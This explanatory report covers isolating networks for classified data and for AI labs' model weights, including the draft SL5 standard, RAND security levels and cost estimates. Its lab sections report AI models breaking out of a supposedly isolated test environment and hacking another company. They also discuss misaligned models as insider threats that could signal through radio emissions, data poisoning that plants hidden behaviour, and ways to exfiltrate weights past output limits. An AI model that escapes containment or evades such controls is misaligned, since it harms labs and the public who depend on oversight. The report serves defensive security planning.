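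Many government AI systems search a store of documents and pass the results to a language model along with the user's question. If the search ignores classification, the answer may contain secrets the user isn't cleared to see. Ron Wilcom of the contractor Clarity Business Solutions recommends a single index that filters documents by attributes, because separate stores can lose context and complicate the work.

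The filter has to act before the model receives the documents, since nobody can rely on a model to withhold text it already has. If the model combines Secret and Unclassified documents, the system must treat the answer as Secret until someone reviews it. The filter does the job of a multilevel operating system, for which older guidance required assurance of EAL6 or higher.

Units in the field cannot open new files if they lose their connection to the key service. They could store keys locally in advance, but an enemy who captured the equipment might then get the keys too.

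### One shared network or several separate ones

Supporters of consolidation argue that it improves security as well as saving money. Stanton told the Senate that a common design gives defenders one well-understood environment to protect instead of many, and that building a mission network from scratch can take months. Separate networks may also lead to deaths. Jason Martin, another DISA official, cited three US F-15s shot down by friendly fire over Kuwait on March 1, 2026. He assumed that poor communication was to blame, but the investigation was still under way, so the case is weak evidence against separate networks.

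The case for separate networks is that they limit how many files a software failure can expose. An attacker who takes over the servers of a separate network gets only that group's files, while a failure of the shared key service could expose every partner's. A stolen laptop exposes roughly the same files under either design, since it exposes those its user could open.

Suppose 12 networks each hold a twelfth of the data, and each has an independent 5 percent chance per year that an attacker takes over its servers. The chance of losing at least one is:

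1 − 0.95¹² = 46 percent

One shared network with the same 5 percent yearly chance of a loss would lose data far less often than the separate networks, but it would lose all the data each time. Either way, the average loss is 5 percent of the data per year. If standardization cut the shared network's risk to 2 percent, its average loss would fall to 2 percent, but in its worst year it would still lose far more than the separate networks would. Separate networks limit the damage less if they hold copies of the same files or run the same faulty software.

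Consolidation makes most sense among partners at the same level. If a label fails there, the file usually reaches a cleared officer of a friendly country, which is much less harmful than a leak to the internet. The risk is greater if a partner protects its computers poorly, because an adversary may already be inside them. This argument does not justify merging Secret and Unclassified networks, where one wrong label could make a file public. SOSi (2025), a contractor that worked on the Indo-Pacific network, expects labeled data and separate networks to coexist for now. Central Command likewise plans to keep a cross-domain solution between its partners and SIPRNet.

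## Separate networks for model weights at AI labs

The companies that build the most capable AI models face a version of the problem that led defense agencies to separate their networks. Their most valuable secrets are model weights, the numbers a model learns during training that determine how it responds. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had reportedly taken some of its systems offline by July 2025. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, reported in October 2026 that it planned to run models in isolated environments. A draft standard from March 2026 would go much further, cutting a lab's whole research network off from the outside and keeping the weights in smaller enclaves within it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced such a network.

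### Why weights suit a separate network

The weights of a leading model take up hundreds of gigabytes or more, according to MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*. Anyone who copies them has the model. Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, that a thief could also remove the lab's safety training.

Many people use a model, but few need to read its weights. An employee types a question, a server applies the weights to it, and only the answer comes back. This resembles a thin client, which displays a Secret document without storing it. The people and programs that do need to read the weights are those that train the model, adjust it afterwards or study the weights to learn how it works. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* suggests limiting how fast data can leave and making most users go through a vetted interface. It suggests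 air-gapped networks, which have no connection to any outside network, for the most flexible kinds of access.

OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* explains that model weights are harder to protect than other valuable software because they are useful only once they are decrypted and on working servers. The *Confidential Inference Paper*, which Anthropic published, adds that inference, the process of producing answers, needs full access to the weights, the question and the answer. Disk encryption therefore protects only copies that are not in use. According to Thiergart, some researchers still had weights on their laptops in 2025, but Thiergart expected labs to confine the weights to data centers.

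Labs also have secrets much smaller than model weights. A better training method may fit in a few lines of code, and Thiergart considers such methods much harder to protect. They can advance a rival's research and help an attacker plan sabotage.

### RAND's security levels

Discussions of lab security usually refer to five levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Nevo was its first author. According to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the RAND researchers identified 38 ways to attack a lab and estimated how feasible each would be for different attackers. Each level describes the strongest attacker that a lab could probably stop:

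- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professionals looking for easy targets
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders
- SL4: routine operations by leading government hackers
- SL5: the highest-priority operations of the most capable governments.

These levels differ from the government's classification levels, which depend on the harm a leak would do, and from Common Criteria levels, which rate the evidence for a single product's security. A lab could buy a data diode with an EAL7 certificate and still be at SL2 if an employee could carry the weights out.

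In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4. Labs do not publish their levels, so this was an informal estimate. Nevo criticized Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass deaths.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have reported

Accounts of lab security often mix isolation with ordinary access control. The difference shows when a Trojan horse runs in the account of an employee who is allowed to read the weights. Fingerprint scans and lists of approved staff don't stop it, because the employee has already passed those checks. If the network blocks outside connections by default, the Trojan horse can send data only to addresses on an approved list, unless it exploits a flaw in the block. On an air-gapped system, the data can't leave until someone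 carries a disk out.

The July 2025 reports about OpenAI described all of these measures. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarized a Financial Times article based on unnamed people close to the company. According to that article, OpenAI had air-gapped parts of its infrastructure, denied internet connections by default and installed fingerprint scanners. It also used "tenting," which limited information about a project to people admitted to it, like a compartment in an intelligence agency. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* added that internal systems stayed offline unless explicitly approved to connect, to keep weights from leaking. Neither account specifies how much of the infrastructure was air-gapped, or whether that part held the weights.

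OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* confirms the default block. It says that programs on the research network may contact only approved outside services, and that private links to some of those services keep the list short. The network therefore still has working connections to the outside. OpenAI's security statement for its partnerships with foreign governments emphasizes two forms of access control, zero trust and the company's approval of every person with access.

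In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked another company (Forlini, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response. OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It now requires stronger confinement for model-written code and has redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one program or service should not be enough to reach the internet or another internal network.

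OpenAI said this work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research." In August, it had not yet moved many workloads for Astra, then an upcoming model, to the new environments. The controls limit what a model or a compromised program can reach, which also makes weights harder to steal, but OpenAI did not describe the controls as an air gap.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* describes a project to simulate, at very small scale, how the company would work under extreme security. The plan included isolated networks, matching physical security and "green lines" for limited remote connections. In May 2026 the company was skeptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, and it postponed the project's first phase from May to September.

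By October Anthropic's position had changed somewhat. It reported that it had built prototype environments and run workloads in them to find out how much productivity it would lose. It had started to put some of the necessary controls into production and planned to run inference in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on the corresponding physical security. Inference is a sensible place to start because a finished model needs fewer changes to its code and data than one in training. Nevo similarly proposed that the first pilot facilities support inference but not the initial training of a model.

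### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, produced the most detailed public design for such a network. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and specialized chips. Security officials from Anthropic and OpenAI and a former NSA cybersecurity director contributed, but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

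The task force assumes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge. The attackers have years to work, up to $1 billion and a government's infrastructure. They might bribe an employee, tamper with a chip, break into a building or attack the network. The defenses are meant to protect the models that a lab designates as needing SL5, along with research, software, inputs and outputs. Inputs and outputs need protection because an attacker could use the inputs to plant hidden behavior in a model, and a rival could train a copy on the outputs.

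Thiergart and colleagues propose a network for a lab that is close to automating AI research. They expect such a lab to get more value from using a model for internal research than from selling access to it, so they can propose a network that no customer can reach.

The design divides a lab into areas with different rules.

| Area | What it may hold | What code may run | Connections |
|---|---|---|---|
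| Black Zone | Nothing that needs SL5 protection | The lab decides | None that lead to protected information |
| SL5 Network | Research, software and lower-risk models | Approved software, plus unreviewed experiments in confined environments | Other SL5 sites, through encrypted links |
| Weight enclave | The weights of protected models | Only tested and signed code | The SL5 Network, with a hardware limit on outgoing data |

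All SL5 Network equipment, including its enclaves, sits in rooms called Red Zones, built to an adapted version of the US government's rules for handling intelligence. These rooms have radio shielding, entrances with two sets of interlocking doors, and no wireless devices. A Black Zone can be in the same building, but no network may connect it to protected information.

The network can cover several sites, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco. Two encryptors from different suppliers protect each link, for the same reason that SecureView puts one VPN inside another. Thiergart and colleagues are not sure that even two encryptors can secure a long-distance link against the attackers they have in mind. They therefore confine each weight enclave to a single facility and forbid direct network links between enclaves.

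A researcher who needs both the internet and the SL5 Network has to use two computers in different rooms. SecureView could show both networks on one screen, but that would put a machine with an internet connection on the SL5 Network, and the draft prohibits all external connections.

### A code change

Suppose a researcher wants to reduce the memory needed by the program that runs a protected model. The researcher writes the new version on the SL5 Network and tests it with a lower-risk model. Unreviewed code may run there in a physical or virtual machine with few privileges. Thiergart and colleagues allow this mainly so that AI models can write and run their own experiments without waiting for a person to review every line.

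A program has to enter a weight enclave to work with the protected model. The lab first tests the program, then signs it with a secret cryptographic key. If anyone alters the program later, the signature no longer matches. The enclave blocks every program the lab has not approved. Its AI chips also check the signatures themselves, so an attacker who controls the computer around a chip still cannot make the chip run unsigned code.

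The researcher may not open an interactive coding session inside the enclave, because every line typed there would be unreviewed code with direct access to the weights. If the new program fails only with the full model, the researcher has to write a diagnostic test outside the enclave, wait for the lab to test and sign it, and then read whatever results the enclave may release. A bug that would take ten minutes to find in an interactive session could take days to find this way.

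A signature shows that the lab approved a program, but not that the program is harmless. Someone could also leak weights by combining approved operations that may each be safe in normal use. For example, one operation might copy data into a temporary area, and another might send the contents of that area out as a result. Thiergart and colleagues suggest making the chips check that operations run in an approved order, or combining operations into larger units that the lab has verified as a whole. Current commercial products have no mechanism that prevents harmful combinations.

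### An external dataset

The researcher also wants to train the model on a collection of mathematics problems from a university. The files first go to a staging area that is physically separate from the lab's internal systems. Automated detectors look for material that could plant hidden behavior in a model or cause it to ignore its rules or make mistakes. They check text, images, audio, video and code, regardless of how the lab plans to use them.

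Files that pass can move to the SL5 Network, and from there to the weight enclave for training. The detectors quarantine anything suspicious or ambiguous, and people review either all of the quarantined files or a sample. The draft's overview calls for human review of all external data, but its detailed rules require it only after quarantine. The detailed rules are more realistic, because a lab that trains on a large part of the internet could not read everything.

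The staging area ensures that every file is checked, but Thiergart and colleagues write that even the best available detectors are insufficient against sophisticated attackers, and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs. A lab records which version of the detector checked each file so that it can rescan old data when the detectors improve.

A bad dataset could also weaken the protection on code. If training on the mathematics problems led a model to overlook a certain kind of flaw, and the lab later used that model to review programs, the model could approve a malicious one. The lab might then sign the program and admit it to the enclave. The draft warns about coordinated attacks on software and training data but offers no specific defense against this sequence.

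### A model output

With the new program and data in place, the researcher asks the protected model to design an experiment. The request enters the enclave through a controlled interface, and the model produces pages of reasoning followed by a plan. The plan leaves through hardware that limits how much data can exit in a given time. The limit should be low enough that copying the weights would take too long to be useful, even if nobody noticed the attempt. Thiergart and colleagues don't give an exact figure because it depends on the size of the model and the threat the lab expects.

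The researcher also has to stay within the limit. The enclave can discard the model's reasoning and release only the plan, or summarize many results before sending them. A less capable model on the SL5 Network can then carry out the plan. Anything larger, such as a copy of the weights for another data center, has to be moved on encrypted disks under physical protection. Labs would then be using sneakernet, which defense agencies spent decades trying to replace, for their most valuable files.

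Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether outputs came from a particular set of weights, which the limit does not do. The check could reveal that an attacker had replaced or altered the model. While developing the prototype, the company began signing all outputs that pass between its internal systems, which has exposed one harmless error.

The plan still stays inside the SL5 Network, which has no public services, so a lab could not sell access to a protected model from there. It could sell models it had not designated for SL5. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether inference could continue at all at this level of security. A task force member who posts as luiscosio described prototypes of very slow gateways that would send questions and answers over a serial cable, a light signal or sound. The prototypes are experiments for much more dangerous future models and are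 not meant to be practical for today's models.

### How this differs from a defense network

The draft borrows much of its physical design from defense practice, but a lab lacks the government institutions that defense relies on. The US government decides what is Top Secret, investigates people who want clearances, and tests cross-domain products through the NSA. Under the draft, a lab decides which models need protection, vets its own staff, and has one of its own security managers certify its buildings. Thiergart and colleagues list the vetting and self-certification among their open questions, and they think labs may need the government's help to vet people well enough.

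The personnel rules would be hard to follow as drafted. Every point of access to the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, where two authorized people must be present at all times and only people at the highest of five trust levels, the one for custodians of the weights, may enter without an escort. Taken literally, the rules would require a researcher who never touches the weights to have either a custodian's clearance or a custodian as an escort all day. Defense agencies avoid this problem on SIPRNet by giving ordinary users a clearance that matches the network, and a later draft could do the same.

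Copying the government's clearance system would cause other difficulties. Thiergart considers it too slow for the industry, and many technical staff at AI labs are not US citizens and would be hard to replace.

The biggest technical difference from defense networks is that a model's outputs have to leave the network that holds its weights. Under the Bell-LaPadula rules, every answer would need a downgrade, which defense networks treat as an exception, because it comes from a program that has read the weights. The draft therefore limits how much data leaves instead of trying to judge all of it, although it also calls for monitoring. Similarly, engineers who cannot close a covert channel can make it too slow to be worth using.

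The limit works for weights because they are so large. It would not stop someone from sending a training method that fits in a few lines of code, so the lab has to rely on the outer air gap and its own staff to protect such methods. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the limit also fails if the useful outputs are not much smaller than the model.

AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, add a problem that NetTop's designers did not have. The designers tried to contain a Trojan horse that might get into Windows, but a lab on the SL5 Network would deliberately let agents write and run programs there, all day and possibly in large numbers. If those programs run in virtual machines, the lab depends on hypervisors like the ones researchers broke out of in 2026. An agent that escaped would still be outside the weight enclaves and cut off from the internet, but it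 could reach other research on the network.

Labs can interview a person's former colleagues, but they cannot vet a model that way. Thiergart and colleagues describe a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, as a distinct kind of insider threat. They believe many defenses against foreign governments will also help against such a model, but they leave specific measures to later versions. They do require shielded equipment racks in the enclaves, partly because an advanced model might send signals by varying its hardware's radio emissions. Thiergart thinks strong containment could delay an AI far more capable than people but could not hold it indefinitely.

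### Would labs accept it?

Many people familiar with the security business would expect labs to reject these rules. Tenting alone slowed OpenAI's work. One person told the Financial Times that "you either had everything or nothing," though SiliconANGLE noted that access later became more selective. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the compartments typical of government programs would reduce labs' productivity too much, and that leading engineers do not want to move to data centers in the desert.

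Competition makes this worse, because a lab that isolates its research may fall behind one that does not. Nevo argues that this discourages any company from being the only one to spend heavily on security. Similarly, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic now considers some of its own safety commitments sensible only if other companies match them.

Defense users also turned down high-assurance products, and NetTop spread as far as it did because it offered less assurance. A lab under pressure could likewise adopt a weaker version of the standard and call it SL5, which would be easier if the lab's own managers certified compliance.

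Thiergart and colleagues accept that some of their requirements are far from current practice but consider bold measures necessary at this level. They believe engineers can adapt the measures to AI work, and they invite labs to send evidence that would change the requirements. Their design already makes a concession by confining the strictest rules to the enclaves, which lets researchers experiment quickly outside them.

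The task force wants labs to prepare by 2028 or 2029, without disconnecting now, so that a lab could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Some of the preparation would hardly affect daily work. For example, *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO*, advice for a lab's head of security, proposes installing extra network cables without using them yet, or recording, with employees' consent, which internet sites they need. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team is building mock data centers in coordination with leading labs.

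This is a good answer to the complaint that preparation is too disruptive, but a weaker one to the competitive problem, because a lab that has to disconnect from the internet will still be at a disadvantage if its rivals stay connected. The schedule may also be too slow. The task force is aiming for 2028 or 2029, but Anthropic considers it plausible that, as soon as early 2027, its AI could fully automate or otherwise dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

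Anthropic's record suggests that a lab may accept part of the design after trying it. Between May and October 2026, Anthropic went from doubting that isolated networks were feasible to planning isolated inference, while giving physical security less attention. For the rest of the design, Nevo proposes that the US government help develop the tools and pay for the first facilities. The government could later require companies to use them, reward companies that did, or let companies choose.

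## What duplication would cost an AI lab

Separating its networks would cost a hypothetical lab with 500 researchers about $41 million a year. More than half of that would pay for extra AI chips, which the lab would need because the networks cannot share them. Most of the rest would be staff time. The extra computers for researchers' desks would account for less than 1 percent of the total.

### The example lab

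The lab has three security domains. The general office network carries email and connects to the internet. An isolated development network holds research code and lower-risk models, and a weight enclave holds the weights of the best model. The example uses the following assumptions, none of which comes from a real lab:

- All 500 researchers need all three domains.
- An hour of a researcher's time costs the lab $250, and each researcher works 240 eight-hour days a year.
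- An administrator or reviewer costs $300,000 a year.
- The AI computing cluster costs $1 billion and lasts four years.
- The lab's rules let one workstation reach all three domains.

The last assumption would be wrong for a lab that followed the draft SL5 standard, which prohibits any link between the research network and the outside. A lab aiming for a lower security level might allow such a link.

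### Desks

At the Air Force Research Laboratory's 2013 prices, three computers cost $2,385 and one SecureView workstation costs $1,069, including $25 for support. For the whole lab, the saving is:

500 × ($2,385 − $1,069) = $658,000

These prices are old, but newer ones would not change the conclusion much. If computers cost twice as much and the software cost the same, the saving would still be less than $1.5 million.

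The saving could also be much smaller. The draft standard bans interactive coding inside the enclave, so researchers might send their requests from the development network and need no separate enclave computer. The workstation would then replace two computers instead of three and save $260,500. If the lab also kept the internet off any machine connected to the development network, every researcher would need two computers anyway and the workstation would save nothing.

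Each domain still needs its own cabling, servers, backups and user accounts, whatever is on the desk. Full copies of lower-level data could double the lab's storage, as they would for an agency with three equal levels. Hiring five administrators for each of the two extra networks, and ten people to review incoming data and code, would cost the lab another $6 million a year, about nine times the one-time saving on desks.

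### Computing power

Dividing the AI chips would cost more. If the enclave is busy while the development network is quiet, the enclave cannot use the idle chips.

Suppose each network needs 100 units of computing power on average, with a standard deviation of 20. The standard deviation measures how far demand typically strays from its average. The lab gives each network enough chips for demand two standard deviations above the average, which, if demand follows a normal bell curve, is enough about 98 percent of the time. Two separate pools then need:

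2 × (100 + 2 × 20) = 280 units

If the two demands are independent, a shared pool needs:

200 + 2 × √(20² + 20²) = 257 units

Separate pools need 9 percent more chips than a shared pool because one network's busy periods often fall when the other is quieter. If the shared cluster costs $1 billion, separate ones cost about $91 million more, or about $23 million a year over four years.

A lab that could not buy more chips would have to split the ones it had. Each network would get about 128 units and would run short about 8 percent of the time, instead of 2 percent.

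The result depends heavily on whether the two demands really are independent.

| How the two demands move | Correlation | Shared pool needed | Extra chips if separate | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always together | 1 | 280 | 0% | $0 |
| Often together | 0.5 | 269 | 4% | $40 million |
| Independently | 0 | 257 | 9% | $91 million |
| Often in opposite directions | −0.5 | 240 | 17% | $167 million |

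Demand might rise on both networks before a major release, which would lower the cost of separating them. It might instead move in opposite directions if researchers used the protected model by day and ran experiments on the development network at night. That pattern would weaken as AI agents took over more of the work, since they can work day and night.

The number of pools also affects how many chips a lab needs. Three equal, independent pools would need 14 percent more chips than one shared pool. A lab with several data centers could easily have that many pools, because Thiergart and colleagues confine each enclave to one facility and forbid network links between enclaves.

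Labs rarely leave chips idle when they have less urgent experiments to run. This works well on the development network, but the enclave accepts only tested and signed code, so the lab would need a stock of approved jobs to keep the enclave's chips busy. The lab could also move some machines between networks as demand changed, a form of periods processing, but it would have to clear every trace of the weights from a machine before moving it out of the enclave.

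### A limit on outgoing data

The draft standard sets no figure for the limit on data leaving the enclave. If the limit were one megabit per second and a model's weights took up one terabyte (8 trillion bits), copying the weights out would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

The same link can carry about 31,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second if each takes four bytes. That is about 62 tokens a second for each of the 500 researchers, and a person reads only about five.

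*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) explains why such a limit is attractive. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data center, a thief cannot have stolen more than that, whatever the method. A thief would also find it hard to use the whole link for 93 days, because the researchers would stop getting answers. A thief who used a tenth of the link would need two and a half years, and by then the model would probably be obsolete.

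The same limit affects different kinds of data very differently. In the table, the model's internal values are the numbers it computes while processing text. The estimate assumes 100 layers with 16,000 two-byte values each.

| Data leaving the enclave | Size | Time at 1 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|
| A 1,000-token answer | 4 KB | 0.03 seconds |
| A training method in a short program | 4 KB | 0.03 seconds |
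| A detailed image | 1 MB | 8 seconds |
| Internal values for 1,000 tokens | 3.2 GB | 7 hours |
| A large error log | 10 GB | 22 hours |
| The model's weights | 1 TB | 93 days |

The limit cannot protect a training method, and it hinders researchers who study how the model works, because they need its internal values. They would have to analyze those values inside the enclave with approved tools and bring out only the results.

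If each researcher ran 20 AI agents that each produced 50 tokens a second, the agents would together produce 500,000 tokens a second, 16 times what the link can carry. Selling access to the model would be even harder. Ten million customers sharing the link would each get about 270 tokens a day, roughly two paragraphs.

The 93-day estimate is also optimistic, because a thief could compress the weights first. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that compressing them to about one bit per parameter is feasible if the thief can retrain the model afterwards. If the original weights used 16 bits per parameter, the stolen copy would be 62.5 GB and take six days to send. To get back to 93 days, the lab would have to cut the limit to a sixteenth of a megabit per second. Each researcher's share would then be about four tokens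 a second, which is slower than most people read.

### Compressing the answers

The lab can also compress the text it sends. A language model predicts how likely each token is to come next, so a compression program can give shorter codes to more likely tokens. The receiver runs the same model to decode the text.

Rinberg and colleagues count about 17 bits per token when no prediction is used. They trained small add-ons to an open model, each for a different topic, such as computer code or fiction. On a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the add-ons reduced the text to about a tenth of its original size, or roughly 1.7 bits per token, compared with about 18 percent for the unmodified model. At 1.7 bits per token, the 1 Mb/s link could carry about 590,000 tokens a second, just enough for all the agents. At the lower limit, it could carry about 37,000 tokens a second, or 74 for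 each researcher.

Shorter answers help further. When Rinberg and colleagues asked a model to rewrite its solutions to competition mathematics problems as briefly as possible, the compressed rewrites were less than 4 percent of the original size. Choosing the most compressible version changed accuracy by only a few percentage points, but they did not test whether the explanations remained clear.

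Another experiment used a version of the game Twenty Questions. A small model outside the enclave drafted an answer and asked yes-or-no questions about it, and the large protected model replied to each with one bit. On easier tests, with ten questions, the small model solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that it had failed and the large model had solved. On harder tests, the range was 7 to 38 percent.

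The small model could achieve much of that improvement without the protected model. On a set of school mathematics problems, it recovered 23 percent with the large model's help and 19 percent when it answered its own questions. On a harder mathematics test, it recovered 7 percent with help and 11 percent alone. A lab that depended on this method would lose much of the advantage of its better model.

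Ordinary compression is therefore more useful, but it is fragile because both sides have to compute exactly the same predictions. Small numerical differences between machines can make the rest of a message unreadable. A thief with access to the model can also use the same methods to send more stolen information per bit. Compression makes a low limit easier to work with, but the lab still has to control who may send data through the link.

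### Time lost by staff

If network separation delays each of 500 researchers by one minute a day, the lab loses 2,000 hours a year, worth $500,000. Over four years, a delay of about 20 seconds a day per researcher would cancel out the $658,000 saved on desks. A lab should therefore be willing to pay much more for a desk setup that saves its researchers time.

If each researcher loses 15 minutes a day signing in again or waiting for files to cross between networks, the lost time costs $7.5 million a year. If 100 researchers also run programs in the enclave and each loses four hours a week waiting for the lab to test and sign their code, that adds $4.8 million a year.

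Little measured evidence exists to check these guesses against. The closest comes from the NSA's Fortezza card, which could have delayed a busy official by 17 minutes a day, near the 15 assumed here. But that delay was in reading email, and researchers may find other work to do while they wait for a file. Productivity figures from Anthropic's isolated prototypes would be a much better guide.

Security updates would also take longer to arrive. A lab that brought them into its isolated networks once a week could wait up to seven days longer for each fix, plus any time for testing. At a large scale, staff could not realistically handle every update carefully by hand. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that the company automatically fixes about 3 million vulnerabilities a month in its containers (packages of a program and the software it needs). An isolated network would need similar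 automation inside it.

Adding everything up, and spreading one-time purchases over four years, gives the cost of separation compared with a single shared system:

| Expense | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Desk computers | Two extra for each researcher | $0.2 million |
| AI chips | 9 percent more than a shared cluster | $22.8 million |
| Administrators and reviewers | 20 extra people | $6.0 million |
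| Waiting for transfers | 15 minutes a day for 500 researchers | $7.5 million |
| Waiting for code approval | Four hours a week for 100 researchers | $4.8 million |
| Total | | $41.3 million |

The total leaves out buildings, cabling and storage, and it counts only wages as the cost of a researcher's delay. A delay can also leave expensive chips doing less useful work. The lab spends about $490 million a year on researchers and chips together, so if separation slowed all its research by 10 percent, the waste would be $49 million, more than everything in the table combined. That estimate also leaves out what the lab might lose by falling behind a competitor.

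### Microsoft's locked-down devices

Microsoft has done something similar on a much larger scale. Its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security program, requires staff to use locked-down devices whenever they access the production systems that run its live services. Microsoft added more than 15,000 of these devices in three months, according to its *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). By April 2025 it had deployed 98,000, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). At the 2024 rate, Microsoft could have equipped all 500 researchers in about three days.

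Microsoft also uses virtual desktops. TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative* reported that 28,000 high-risk users had moved to secure virtual machines. These are probably the same users mentioned in Microsoft's *Securing our future* (November 2025), which describes moving higher-risk users to a locked-down version of Azure Virtual Desktop. That service runs a person's desktop on a server, much as a thin-client system does.

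Microsoft did not require everyone to use virtual desktops, and a lab could be selective too. If only 200 of the 500 researchers had to work across the isolated networks, the yearly cost of waiting for transfers would fall from $7.5 million to $3 million.

The program has also restricted where software comes from. Programmers usually build software partly from free packages downloaded from the internet, and an attacker can hide malicious code in one. Microsoft's earlier progress report, *Securing our future* (April 2025), describes a central service that supplies developers with open-source packages under the company's control. By July 2026 Microsoft was blocking 83 percent of its build pipelines, the automated systems that turn code into finished software, from using unapproved sources. This arrangement resembles the staging area in the draft SL5 standard, except that Microsoft's developers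 can still reach the internet by other routes.

Network isolation has been slower. Around 500,000 cloud resources were enforcing Microsoft's new network boundaries, according to the November 2025 figures on its page tracking the program. More than 1.1 million others were still in a learning mode, which lets administrators study the traffic before blocking it. A lab would need a similar trial period to find out which connections its researchers depend on.

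By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months into its Secure Future Initiative (SFI). That figure covers the whole program, including passwords, software flaws and attack detection, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a locked-down device. The program is unfinished. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. There were 28 objectives in April 2025, so if the number has not changed, ten were further behind.

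Microsoft's example is encouraging for desk machines because it shows that a company can require tens of thousands of people to use restricted ones. It is less helpful for weight enclaves because Microsoft's devices connect to working networks and cloud services, not air-gapped ones, and the progress summaries give the number of devices and users but not the hours lost.

### Four designs for the lab

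The lab could use separate computers, virtual machines, thin clients or a single multilevel system that labels all its data. The thin-client price in the table is the highest FedTech gave in 2009, and the others use the 2013 prices.

| | Separate computers | Virtual machines | Thin clients | One labeled system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desks for 500 people | $1,192,500 | $534,500 | $149,500, plus servers | $397,500, plus the system itself |
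| Networks and AI chips | Separate | Separate | Separate | Shared |
| Software that keeps domains apart at the desk | None | A hypervisor on each desk | The clients and a distribution server | The shared operating system |
| What one break-in there could reach | One domain | One researcher's domains | The sessions of up to 200 people | Every domain, including the weights |

The first three designs all use the same separate networks and the same extra chips. Their desk costs differ by about $1 million at most, so the lab should choose among them mainly on security and convenience.

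Thin clients suit AI researchers better than they suited intelligence analysts who worked with satellite images, because researchers mostly work with text and code at their desks and already run their heavy computing on servers.

The lab could avoid relying on a distribution server by giving each researcher an ordinary PC for the office network and a thin client that connects only to the development network. Researchers would reach the enclave from the development network, through the enclave's controlled interface. At the old prices, the two devices would cost $1,094 per person, or $547,000 for the lab before servers. That is about the same as the cost of 500 virtualized workstations, but no device on a desk would connect to both the internet and the research network. To follow the draft standard, the lab would also have to put the two devices in different rooms, so researchers would have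 to walk between them.

If researchers constantly needed to compare material from two networks side by side, virtual machines could save enough time to justify the risk of a hypervisor flaw, particularly if the internet stayed on a separate PC. Local virtual machines would also be better than thin clients if the network often failed.

Of the four, only a single labeled system could avoid the larger expenses, because it could share chips between domains and keep one copy of each file. But unreviewed experiments would have to run on the same system that holds the weights, and a flaw in its operating system could expose the weights to the internet. People or trusted software would still have to release every answer from the protected model, so the lab would save less than the full $41.3 million a year.

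Whether the saving from a shared system is worthwhile depends on how much a theft would cost. If losing the weights cost the lab $10 billion, separate networks would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of theft by about 0.4 percentage points a year. If the loss were $1 billion, they would have to reduce it by about 4 points. A lab that counts only its own losses could reasonably prefer the shared system when a government, worried about what a hostile state might do with the model, would want separate networks.
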